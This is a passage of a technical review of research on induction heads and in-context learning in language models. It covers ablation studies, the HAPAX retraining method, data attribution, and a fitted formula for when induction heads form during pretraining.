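| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Accuracy drops |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

The model can still copy English words after either group of heads is ablated, because the other group can copy them too. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. Llama-3-8B, given a short Python loop to copy, wrote an equivalent list comprehension. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, where removing token heads also damaged translation.

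Concept heads are also distinct from function-vector heads, even though in each Llama model one head ranked first on both measures. The researchers took the outputs of concept heads while Llama-2-7B translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. Moving the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one changed the output language to English but kept the meaning. This did not work for every pair of languages, since the Spanish–Italian vector failed to make a Japanese–Chinese prompt produce Italian.

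Translation from examples therefore seems to need both the word's meaning and the task. This is closer to the 2022 proposal than Yin and Steinhardt's ablations alone would suggest, because concept heads still find and copy something from the context, although they don't copy tokens.

Some heads seem to apply the same principle to operations. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". A group of heads, arranged much like an induction circuit, passes on the instruction to add one. In Llama 2 7B, none of these heads were among the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues' method finds, so other heads can carry a task too.

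Researchers also disagree about how to classify these mechanisms. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes heads that identify the possible labels from heads that steer the model towards the right one. It groups both induction heads and task vectors with the heads that identify labels.

### A small network that has to infer the task

Most small-model experiments on induction heads used tasks that copying can solve. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) changed Reddy's task so that copying can't solve it. Each of 64 item classes has a randomly assigned label under each of three tasks. The network receives four items labelled under one task, then a query that is not among them. It must infer which task is in use and recall the query's label under that task.

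A two-layer attention-only network with one head per layer and a small classifier learned this in three stages, each with its own circuit:

| Stage | Accuracy | What the network uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | The query alone |
| 2 | About 75% | The query and the labels in the context |
| 3 | 100% | The query and each item paired with its label |

With a single task and the query always in the context, the same network formed an ordinary induction head in one jump.

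The second stage is surprising, because the network does well while ignoring which label belongs to which item. Minegishi and colleagues explained this with a simpler version that has two tasks, and in which no two items share a label within a task. Suppose "cat" has label 3 under one task and 7 under the other. If another item in the context has label 7, "cat" can't also be 7, so the answer is 3. With K classes and four examples, the chance that one of the two candidate labels appears in this way is 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the network guesses. The expected accuracy is

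½ + 2/(K − 1),

or 79% for 8 classes, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Networks restricted to the second-stage circuit matched these predictions almost exactly.

Such a circuit should tolerate wrong labels, and accuracy with shuffled labels did rise in the second stage. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that a similar circuit explains why language models often lose little accuracy when the labels in a prompt are random.

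With two heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly because the heads developed different circuits in parallel, but the attention patterns still changed abruptly. A large model could therefore change suddenly inside even if its accuracy curve is smooth. The evidence from large models is limited. In GPT-2 XL, labels attended to their example texts mostly in early layers, and the query attended to the labels mostly in later ones, the same order as in the small network. However, the team averaged over all heads in each layer and did not test whether the pattern affects the answer.

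The final circuit and an induction circuit both combine each item with its label in the first layer. In the second layer, an induction head attends to an item that matches the query, while the final circuit uses evidence from all the pairs.

### A step towards the task heads, or only an earlier arrival

Yin and Steinhardt examined seven Pythia models at eight training snapshots. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 (roughly 2 billion tokens), close to the window that Olsson and colleagues had described. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared and kept improving long afterwards.

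Many heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. There are related signs in OLMo-2-7B, where some concept induction heads were first good at copying single tokens, though this was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. Xu found that even dominant induction heads lose the induction pattern during training, but they do not necessarily become function-vector heads.

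Yin and Steinhardt favor the conjecture that induction is a step towards the function-vector mechanism, which replaces induction because it works better for few-shot tasks. They also considered that a head might keep doing induction while taking on other work, which would lower its measured induction score. But function-vector heads with low induction scores are important too, which is hard to explain if induction is an essential part of what they do. Some of these heads had low induction scores throughout training, which is a problem for the favored conjecture.

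The alternative is that induction heads appear earlier only because copying is simpler to learn and useful on so much text. Some heads would still change roles, but the later role would not depend on the earlier one. Minegishi and colleagues' network shows that this is possible in principle, since it learned to infer tasks without first forming an induction head. However, it is much smaller than a language model, and its training data did not reward copying.

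Snapshots of ordinary training can't distinguish between these readings, because induction heads form first under both. Yin and Steinhardt proposed removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* later reported a similar test that weakened the incentive to copy.

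## Retraining language models with the copying signal removed or strengthened (2025–2026)

Ablating parts of a trained model shows which ones it uses, but not which ones were necessary for learning. If few-shot accuracy collapses without the induction heads, the model might still have learned the same tasks another way had those heads never formed. If accuracy stays high, the heads might still have helped other heads form earlier in training, as in Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture that induction is a step towards the function-vector mechanism.

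To test such ideas, researchers have to change the training and compare the resulting models. Four studies did this, though they did not all measure the same thing. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, first posted in November 2025, removed most of the incentive to copy. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* deleted or duplicated the training texts that most affect induction heads. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed how much individual tokens count during training. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, gave models extra practice at copying.

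| Study | Largest model retrained | Measure of in-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* | 2.8 billion parameters | Few-shot accuracy and the in-context learning score |
| *Mechanistic Data Attribution* | 160 million | A version of the in-context learning score |
| Wang and Murfet | 3 million | None |
| Sabry and Belz | 1 billion | Few-shot accuracy |

### Attempts to block the heads directly

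*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* first tried to keep induction heads from forming by adding a penalty to the loss for attention that matched prefixes. When the penalty was based on attention in random repeated sequences, the heads still matched prefixes and copied in natural text. When it was based on attention in the training text itself, prefix-matching scores fell on both random sequences and natural text, but the model could still copy random sequences, so a low score does not prove that a model cannot copy. The model's heads attended one position later than an induction head would and found the information they needed there.

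The team also reset a head to random weights whenever its prefix-matching score passed 0.3. In a 160-million-parameter model, this produced about three times as many induction heads as ordinary training. When the team reset the optimiser's stored information about those heads as well, training stalled. Training kept producing some way to copy as long as copying lowered the loss, so the team changed the loss instead.

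### Leaving repeated pairs out of the loss

The resulting method is called HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It drops a position from the loss if the token there and the token before it have already occurred as a pair in the same context. The loss is the average over the remaining positions. Take this short text, again treating each name as one token:

Maria Lopez met Pedro Chen. Maria Lopez

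The second "Lopez" does not count because "Maria Lopez" has occurred before. The second "Maria" counts because no earlier "Maria" came after a full stop, so an induction head could not have predicted it. The model can still use every token as context.

The rule not only removes the benefit of copying but also penalizes it. If the next token had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, the pair would be a repeat and the position would not count toward the loss. At every position that does count, a HAPAX model that copies like an induction head therefore predicts the wrong token and raises its loss. Training teaches the model to avoid repeating pairs, which affects several of the results below.

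The main experiment compared two 1-billion-parameter models, one trained normally and one with HAPAX. Both used the settings of the public Pythia models, started from the same random weights and trained on 41.7 billion tokens. HAPAX removed 13.2 billion of these tokens, or 31.7%, from the loss.

### How much copying remained

To test copying, the team showed each model 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's. It also did worse on nearly all the extractive few-shot tasks. When the task was to choose the first of three words, its accuracy was 19.1%, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

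Dropping almost a third of the positions might have slowed learning in general. To check this, the team trained a third model, dropping the same number of positions per context at random. The table shows the three models after 5,000 steps, about a quarter of the way through training.

| Training | Copying accuracy | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random positions dropped | 93.5% | 2.70 |
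| Repeated pairs dropped (HAPAX) | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Which positions are chosen clearly matters, not just how many. The control run covers the period in which copying normally appears, but it ended at this point, so it cannot show how random dropping would affect few-shot learning by the end of training.

HAPAX made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its loss on held-out text was 1.09 nats higher, so the probability it assigned to the correct token was, on average, about a third as high. The held-out text still contains the repeated pairs that the model has learned to avoid.

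In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads had prefix-matching scores above 80%. Many heads' scores rose suddenly early in training and later fell. In the HAPAX model, only one head scored above 80%, and prefix matching developed gradually, over about 1,800 steps. Many of the heads that matched prefixes in this model did not copy. Of the ten with the highest scores, six lowered the probability of the correct token, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

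The team suggests that some matching survived because a model can use previous-token heads for other purposes, such as assembling words from fragments, and later heads may draw on the information they supply. To test this, the researchers took the output of a layer with a strong previous-token head from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some of the heads that responded were also among the strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of training, so their random starting weights may already have favoured matching. The effect is small and does not account for a score above 80%.

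The model also seems to have regained some ability to copy. Its accuracy was 13.3% after 5,000 steps, about 86% below the ordinary model's, but the gap had narrowed to 66% by the end. HAPAX therefore tests what happens when copying is weak and develops gradually, rather than when it is absent.

### Tasks whose answer is not in the prompt

The team then tested the models on 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% accuracy and the HAPAX model averaged 19.5%, which looks like almost no difference.

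But some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the correct one may appear in the examples by chance. One task, which asks what instrument a musician plays, has only four possible answers. If all four were equally common, the correct one would appear among five examples 76% of the time. The team therefore repeated the tests with the correct answer excluded from the examples.

| Type of task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
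|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8 tasks) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Questions about whole sentences or passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

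The HAPAX model did much worse in the last category, which includes judging sentiment and sorting news by topic, even though the overall averages were nearly equal. On the other 31 tasks, it was slightly ahead, averaging about 20.4% against 18.8%.

Excluding the answer does not make the comparison entirely fair either. All the answers in a prompt follow the same punctuation, so giving an earlier answer again would repeat a pair made up of the punctuation and that answer. The HAPAX model has learned that such a repetition is never correct. This hurts it in the standard test, where an earlier answer is often correct, and helps it when the correct answer is certain to be new.

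The sentiment task shows how large this effect can be. Its only answers are "positive" and "negative", so excluding the correct one leaves five examples that all have the other label. A model can then succeed by naming the missing label without judging the sentence. Excluding the answer lowered the ordinary model's score from 64.6% to 2.7% but raised the HAPAX model's from 17.4% to 36.8%. In a later pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model's score rose from 28.8% to 86.7%. The HAPAX model's lead of seven percentage points across all tasks with the answer excluded therefore overstates how much better it infers tasks.

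Tasks whose answers rarely recur provide better evidence, because the exclusion makes no difference to them. The HAPAX model scored 78.2% at turning verbs into the past tense, against 55.3% for the ordinary model, and 76.6% at forming plurals, against 63.9%. It also matched or slightly exceeded the ordinary model on most of the translation tasks. The ordinary model may have made some of its errors by copying wrong answers from the examples, but a model with seriously impaired task inference could hardly do as well as the HAPAX model did.

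Both models were more accurate on most tasks with five examples than with one, so they did learn from the examples. The HAPAX model also formed function-vector heads and concept induction heads, and removing the function-vector heads again reduced accuracy on abstractive tasks. With the answer excluded, the two models began to improve at about the same time. These abilities therefore do not require a large group of strong induction heads to form suddenly. A weaker version of Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture could still be true, because the HAPAX model kept one strong prefix-matching head and some ability to copy.

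Ablation can also mislead about how an ability develops, because a trained model may rely on parts that a differently trained model needs less. In this comparison, removing the two strongest previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero but affected the HAPAX model less.

### How firmly the result holds

The main experiment used one training run per condition. The team also trained two more pairs of models from other random starting points, on different hardware and with a different number format. Eight heads in one ordinary model and nine in the other scored above 80% on prefix matching, compared with one and two in the HAPAX models. With the answer excluded, abstractive accuracy stayed below 3% until about step 3,000 and then rose in both kinds of model.

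The models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. In the standard test, average abstractive accuracy was 23.0% for the ordinary model and 25.2% for the HAPAX model. The ordinary model again did much better on questions about whole sentences or passages, scoring 41.2% against the HAPAX model's 23.2%.

Both 1-billion-parameter models translated only about 2% of the Polish words correctly and found a correct synonym about as rarely. If neither model can do a task, comparing them provides little evidence about whether learning it requires induction heads. Testing more complex reasoning from examples would need larger models.

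A stricter version of HAPAX also treated similar tokens as repeats, such as "National" with and without a leading space, and so dropped 52.5% of the positions. Copying accuracy fell by 89%. Abstractive accuracy also fell, to 10.9% in the standard test and 12.8% with the answer excluded, but translation improved to 7.9%. The stricter rule removes much useful information unrelated to exact copying, and the team had no control that dropped as many positions at random. The lower abstractive accuracy could therefore come from the lost training signal or from the loss of copying that the main version had left in place.

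### What the in-context learning score measures

Results on the in-context learning score were very different from those on the abstractive tasks. In the two additional ordinary models, the score rose quickly to 0.45 nats at step 1,600 and then stayed at about 0.42, close to the value Olsson and colleagues reported. In the HAPAX models, it stayed near zero until about step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning that these models predicted the 500th token of a text worse than the 50th.

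A simplified calculation shows how copying alone can produce these values. Suppose repeated pairs account for 15% of the tokens at the 50th position and 35% at the 500th, because later tokens have more text before them. Suppose also that the loss on all other tokens is 3.0 nats at both positions, so the model gets no better at predicting them as the context grows.

| Loss on repeated pairs | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | Score |
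|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0: no copying | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.0: copies well | 2.70 | 2.30 | 0.40 |
| 5.0: avoids repeats | 3.30 | 3.70 | −0.40 |

The second model gets a normal score although it uses the context only to copy. The third has a negative score because the tokens it predicts worst become more common later in the text.

To see how much of the real score comes from copying, the team recalculated it using only texts in which induction could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. On these texts, the ordinary model's score no longer jumped. The HAPAX model scored at least as well and had lower loss at both positions.

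The sudden rise in the score therefore mostly reflects the model learning to copy, which agrees with the ablations by Olsson and colleagues in small models. This makes the score weaker evidence of in-context learning in general, since a model can have a negative score and still infer tasks from examples. It also helps explain the bump in the loss, because learning to copy noticeably lowers the average loss when almost a third of all tokens complete a repeated pair.

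The same finding may explain why models of very different sizes have almost the same score. If most of the score comes from copying, a larger model has little room to improve it, because the amount of repetition depends on the text and even a two-layer model copies well. Nobody has tested this explanation by splitting the score in the original models.

### Changing how much repeated tokens count

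Wang and Murfet controlled induction heads more directly, but in a far smaller model. They used the two-layer attention-only architecture of Hoogland and colleagues, with 3 million parameters and 16 heads. They estimated how strongly each token affects each head, instead of looking for repeated pairs in the text.

Their measure, susceptibility, is based on small random changes to a trained model's weights. For each token and head, it records whether changes to that head that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on that token. Each token thus gets 16 numbers, one per head. Wang and Murfet used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in these numbers. The second component separates tokens that continue an earlier sequence from other tokens, and the heads of the induction circuit from the rest of the model.

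Wang and Murfet then trained new models in which a token's weight in the loss depended on its value on this component. Tokens above 0 kept their normal weight of 1. Tokens below −2, which are typical of repeated sequences, received a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting. Tokens in between received intermediate weights; for example, a token at −1 had a weight of 2.5 in the setting with a maximum weight of 4. They trained four models for each setting.

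With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Normal models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. The previous-token heads changed in a similar way.

This is good evidence that the incentive to predict repeated text controls whether and when induction heads form. The evidence doesn't extend to few-shot learning or the in-context learning score, because Wang and Murfet measured neither. Loss on ordinary text was highest in the models with a weight of 0, as one would expect if they could not copy, and lowest in the normal models. Extra induction heads therefore did not make a better language model, at least when training gave other tokens relatively less weight.

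As a side effect, suppressing the repeated tokens changed how the heads responded to parts of words, word endings and numbers. Estimating the susceptibilities for this experiment also took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once.

### Deleting and duplicating influential texts

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* ranked whole training samples for Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. The researchers used influence functions, a statistical method that estimates how a trained model would change if one sample counted slightly more. They estimated each sample's effect on how strongly a chosen induction head raises the logit of the token it should copy. The calculation uses the gradient of this quantity, the gradient of the loss on each sample, and an estimate of the curvature of the loss, all restricted to the weights of that head.

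The highest-ranked samples were full of repetition. They included XML and LaTeX code, database records and meaningless strings that repeat the same few characters. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total estimated influence. Samples chosen for one induction head also affected the others, which suggests that these samples encourage induction in general.

To test whether the estimated influence was causal, the researchers retrained the models, either removing up to about 10% of the samples in the period when induction heads form or inserting extra copies of them. Removing influential samples delayed the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had almost no effect. All versions eventually reached similar prefix-matching scores, so the influential samples affect the speed of development more than its outcome.

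The benefit from context appeared later when the induction heads formed later, and sooner when they formed sooner. The researchers measured this benefit with a variant of the in-context learning score that compares the loss at the 500th token of Wikipedia articles with the average loss over the first 50 tokens. The paper presents the result as direct causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, while allowing that hidden confounders could remain.

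The evidence is convincing for the ability that the score measures. However, retraining changes the data for the whole model, so anything else that repetitive text teaches could also affect the score. The researchers didn't separate repeated pairs from other tokens or test few-shot accuracy. Given the results with HAPAX, most of the change in their score probably comes from copying.

They then had a language model describe the patterns in the influential samples and write programs to generate artificial examples of them. Adding these examples raised induction scores by 10–16% in the four model sizes, without detectably changing the loss on Wikipedia text or the results of a factual knowledge test. They again did not test few-shot learning.

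### Extra practice at copying

Sabry and Belz tested few-shot accuracy after strengthening the copying signal. They inserted short artificial passages into the training data of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. In the first version, each passage contained 20 random tokens, a space, and the same tokens again. A second version repeated the tokens in reverse order, and a third mixed the two. The chance of inserting a passage before each natural text started at 50% and fell steadily to zero by the end of training.

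Sabry and Belz held the amount of computation constant, so every inserted passage replaced some natural text. They trained three models for each condition and tested them on 14 standard benchmarks and 19 simpler tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection.

The extra practice did not consistently help. On the standard benchmarks, the differences were within the noise. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text scored 24.2%, and the best of the others scored 24.3%. On the simpler tasks, the smaller models performed similarly in all conditions, but at 1 billion parameters the model trained only on natural text was clearly the best.

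Copying practice did not strengthen induction at every model size, so this result doesn't clearly show that stronger induction heads fail to improve few-shot learning. In the two smaller sizes, copying practice spread induction over slightly more heads and produced it in earlier layers. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had stronger induction, with higher peak scores and 12 heads showing some induction activity, compared with 6 in the best of the other models. This was also the only size at which few-shot accuracy clearly differed, and the natural-text model did better.

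Sabry and Belz also tested whether the models needed their induction heads. They removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, with at least one per layer, and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random heads. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the simpler tasks.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | Copying practice: induction heads removed | Copying practice: random heads removed |
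|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained on natural text lost more accuracy at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that a training method can make induction heads more visible without making the model depend on them more. They suggest that early practice creates several heads that can replace one another. This fits the redundancy that Singh and colleagues found in their small network. However, these ablations can be noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest model produced a gain of 17%.

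Copying practice displaced natural text, which may be another reason for the lack of improvement. It raised the loss on held-out text by about 0.17 nats at 0.13 billion parameters and by about 0.06 nats at 1 billion. Any benefit from better copying would have had to offset this increase.

### Which disagreements come from the measure

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* links induction heads causally to in-context learning, while *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports in-context learning with few such heads. Their results mostly agree when compared on the same measure. In both studies, weakening induction lowered the in-context learning score or delayed its improvement. Few-shot accuracy on abstractive tasks did not follow this pattern, but only one study tested it.

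The results of Sabry and Belz are harder to explain in this way. More copying practice didn't help on their simpler tasks, even though some of these are extractive, such as choosing a word from a list, and accuracy on such tasks fell sharply in the HAPAX experiment when copying was weak. A likely reason is that ordinary text already provides plenty of practice. The ordinary 1-billion-parameter model in the HAPAX experiment could copy random sequences with 93.7% accuracy after a quarter of its training, which left little room for improvement. The effects of removing and strengthening the copying signal are therefore not simply opposites, even when researchers use the same measure.

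It is still unclear how much classification with a few fixed labels depends on induction. The HAPAX models did much worse on these tasks, which agrees with the ablations by Crosbie and Shutova. But the HAPAX models had also learned to avoid labels that had already appeared, which alone could lower their accuracy. A cleaner experiment would keep enough repeated pairs in the loss that copying neither helps nor hurts on average, then test whether the model can still use labels from its prompt.

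## Predicting when induction heads form (2025–2026)

Olsson and colleagues saw the phase change at about the same point in models of every size, but the models also shared other settings that could affect the timing. Later researchers either measured when induction heads formed in many language models and fitted a formula to the results, or derived the timing for small networks trained on artificial data. With longer contexts, induction heads form after fewer training steps on natural text but after more steps in the derivations.

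### A formula for the onset

The formula comes from Tatsuya Aoyama, Ethan Wilcox and Nathan Schneider, linguists at Georgetown University. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, they trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size B (the number of texts the model processes before each update of its weights) and the context length C (the number of tokens in each text). Including six public Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, they had 35 models that formed induction heads.

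They fitted three line segments to the rise of each model's best prefix-matching score, for the flat start, the steep rise and the levelling off. The onset is the point where the steep segment begins. It follows the formula

updates to onset = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

where e^13.26 is about 574,000. With B = 16 and C = 1,024, B^0.37 is 2.79 and C^0.62 is 73.5, so the onset comes after 574,000 / 205, or about 2,800 updates. Each update processes 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, for a total of 46 million.

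Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates before induction heads start to form by 23%, and doubling the context length reduces it by 35%. But each update then processes twice as many tokens, so by that point the model has trained on 55% more text in the first case and 30% more in the second.

Model size had no detectable effect on the onset. According to the confidence interval, making a model ten times as large could move the onset at most about 26% earlier or 33% later. This agrees with the shared window that Olsson and colleagues saw, and it means one can estimate the onset in a large model by training a small one with the same settings.

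The predicted and observed numbers of tokens at onset have a correlation of .986. This figure is flattering, because the number of tokens is the number of updates times B times C, so B and C help determine both sides of the comparison. Predicting the updates in models left out of the fit is a stricter test, and there the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. The team also repeated six settings with three random starting points each:

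| Batch size | Context length | Updates, formula | Updates, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The random starting point made little difference. The observed effect of each setting shrank as its value increased. Going from 256 to 1,024 tokens of context halved the number of updates, but going from 1,024 to 2,048 reduced it by only 11%, where the formula predicts 35%. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 also helped less than predicted. The formula therefore summarizes the middle of the range well but is risky to use beyond it.

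An earlier onset is not always better. With a context length of 1,024 and a fixed budget of a billion tokens, induction heads formed after fewer updates when the batch size was larger than 64, but a batch size of 64 gave the lowest final loss.

### How much repetition the heads need

Longer texts contain more repetition, so Aoyama and colleagues also studied repetition separately. They measured it with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is how often such a repeated token has the same successor as before. Take this sequence:

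A B C D E F A B E F

Four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A and the second E have the same successors as before, the second B does not, and the second F has no successor, so the reliability is 0.5.

The team trained 60 small models on artificial text in which they set both numbers. When reliability was 0.1, induction heads never formed, however frequent the repeats were. When frequency was 0.1, they formed at every tested reliability from 0.3 upward. A frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1 produces as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9, but in the first case a head that copies would be wrong nine times out of ten.

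The team fitted a boundary at which the best head's prefix-matching score reaches 0.5:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The reliability has to be 0.89 if 1% of tokens are repeats, 0.37 if 10% are, and 0.20 if 50% are. Near this boundary, other properties of the data matter too. When 10% of tokens were repeats and the reliability was 0.3, heads formed in fully synthetic data only if token frequencies followed Zipf's law and the vocabulary had groups of tokens with similar successors, as natural language does.

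Models trained on 64-token stretches of ordinary web text formed induction heads, even though that text falls on the side of the boundary where they aren't expected to form. Its frequency averages 0.17 and its reliability 0.07. This is probably because the artificial text spreads reliable repetition evenly over all tokens, while real text concentrates it in names and set phrases, which a head can learn to copy while largely ignoring the rest. The boundary shows that reliability matters more than frequency, but its exact values don't carry over to natural text.

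Repetition seems to affect the strength of the heads more than their timing, though it probably affects both. When the team varied the share of natural texts with at least one repeated pair, more repetition led to a steeper rise and higher final scores but had no significant effect on the onset. With so few models, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Wang and Murfet did bring the onset forward by giving repeated tokens more weight, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* did so by duplicating repetitive texts.

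### The formula and the models of 2022

Aoyama and colleagues did not apply their formula to the models of Olsson and colleagues, so the estimates below are not from either paper. Olsson and colleagues' small models processed about 10 billion tokens in 10,000 steps, or about a million tokens per step. That is roughly 128 texts of 8,192 tokens. With B = 128 and C = 8,192, the formula gives about 360 updates, or 0.4 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues reported a window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in general, and 1 to 3 billion for the small models.

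Part of the gap comes from the definition of onset. The formula predicts when the prefix-matching score begins to rise, while the 2022 window covers the whole rise of the in-context learning score. This difference alone is unlikely to explain a factor of six or more between 0.4 billion tokens and the start of the general window.

The context length of 8,192 is also far outside the range of the fit, and the benefit of longer contexts was already shrinking within that range. If contexts beyond 1,024 tokens save no updates, the onset at a batch size of 128 stays at the observed 970 updates, or about 1.0 billion tokens in the 2022 models.

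The learning-rate warm-up could have caused a similar delay. It lasted for 1.5 billion tokens in the small models of 2022, compared with 10 million in the 50-million-parameter models behind the formula. If the learning rate rose linearly, and an update at half the full rate makes half as much progress, the formula's prediction rises from 0.37 billion tokens to about 1.1 billion. Adding the assumption about long contexts raises it to about 1.8 billion, in the middle of the range for the small models.

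These assumptions are crude, and the two studies may also have used different peak learning rates. But they show that the 2022 timing conflicts only with the formula's extrapolation, not with the measurements behind it. The training text is a less likely cause of the mismatch. The 2022 data included books and code, and such mixed collections tend to be more repetitive than web text, which should make induction heads form earlier if it has any effect.

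### Timings in models with a billion parameters

In June 2026, Xu published timings of induction head formation for three public models with about a billion active parameters. A head counted as an induction head if it attended at least 50 times as strongly to the correct token as to the average other token.

| Model | Tokens per update | First snapshot with at least three induction heads | Full training |
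|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2.1 million | 6 billion tokens | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 2.1 million | 23 billion | 3.0 trillion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.2 million | 20 billion | 5.1 trillion |

These figures are upper limits, because the snapshots are far apart. OLMoE's earliest published snapshot, at 20 billion tokens, already had induction heads. Xu's main set of Pythia snapshots jumps from 1.1 to 6.3 billion tokens, but a separate test at 2.1 billion found a head that attended 125 times as strongly to the correct token.

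For Pythia 1B, with a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048, the formula predicts an onset at about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Xu's measurements agree, though this is not an independent test because Pythia 1B was one of the models used to fit the formula. In the induction head that was strongest at the end of training, attention to the correct token was 0.2 times the average after 256 updates, 3.9 times after 512 and 172 times after 3,000. The start of the rise and the first fully formed heads can therefore be more than a billion tokens apart in the same model.

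OLMo 1B is harder to reconcile with the formula, which predicts that its induction heads start forming at around a billion tokens for any usual batch size. According to the paper's text, the model's first induction head appeared at about 10 billion tokens, although one of the paper's tables includes a head at 2 billion. Either OLMo's heads took much longer to strengthen or the formula fails for this model. The earliest snapshot, at 2 billion tokens, is too late to show which.

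Xu also found an early sign that an induction head is forming. For each head, he computed the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of directions in which the head's output varies across 2,000 test sequences. In the same Pythia head, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, before the head attended to the correct token more than to others. In all ten induction heads he examined, the ratio was high by the time the head met the threshold. It also rises in heads that take on other roles, so it indicates that a head is specialising but not which role it will take on.

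OLMo 1B also went through another abrupt change, long after its induction heads had formed. Between 117 and 264 billion training tokens, the share of its heads that attend mainly to the first token of a text jumped from 7% to 70%.

### Why the plateau ends

The fitted formula describes the timing but doesn't explain it. Gibson and colleagues derived when a network in their ten-symbol Markov-chain task leaves the single-count plateau and switches to pair counts, for the case where every sequence comes from a new chain.

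The ten symbols are interchangeable, so an attention score can depend only on whether symbols match and how far apart they are. This reduces the network to eight parameters plus weights for relative position. When the researchers trained this reduced network, the switch depended mainly on two quantities, δ and β. The first, δ, sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous symbol, and β sets how strongly the second layer attends to positions whose first-layer output matches the current symbol. If both are very large, the network has a complete induction circuit.

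On the plateau, β and δ are both near zero. Each layer attends evenly to the whole sequence and retrieves the single counts. If one replaces the sums over the sequence with their long-run averages, the loss depends on β and δ only through their product, so changing one while the other is zero has no effect. The plateau is then a saddle point, as in the toy example with two parameters. But the product is also positive when both factors are negative, so this argument doesn't explain why training always moves towards the induction head.

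This happens because the sequences are finite, which adds two small slopes to the loss. The slope for β comes from the symbols that tend to follow the current one. Suppose the current symbol is 2 and 0 often follows 2. With even attention, the first layer gives each position the average of all symbols up to that point. At a position with a 0, a 2 has often just occurred, so 2s make up slightly more of the average than at other positions. Attending more to positions whose average contains more 2s therefore puts slightly more attention on 0s, which improves the prediction. At position i, the effect is about 1/i, because the preceding symbol is one of i symbols in the average.

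The slope for δ has a different cause. In these random chains, the chance that a symbol recurs two steps later averages 10.8% instead of 10%, because some symbols tend to follow themselves. Repeating the previous symbol is therefore a slightly better prediction than chance, so training rewards attention to that symbol, even though the finished induction circuit does not use it this way.

For sequences of length N, the two quantities grow at the following rates near the plateau:

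rate of β ≈ I H_N / 3N

rate of δ ≈ F / 3N

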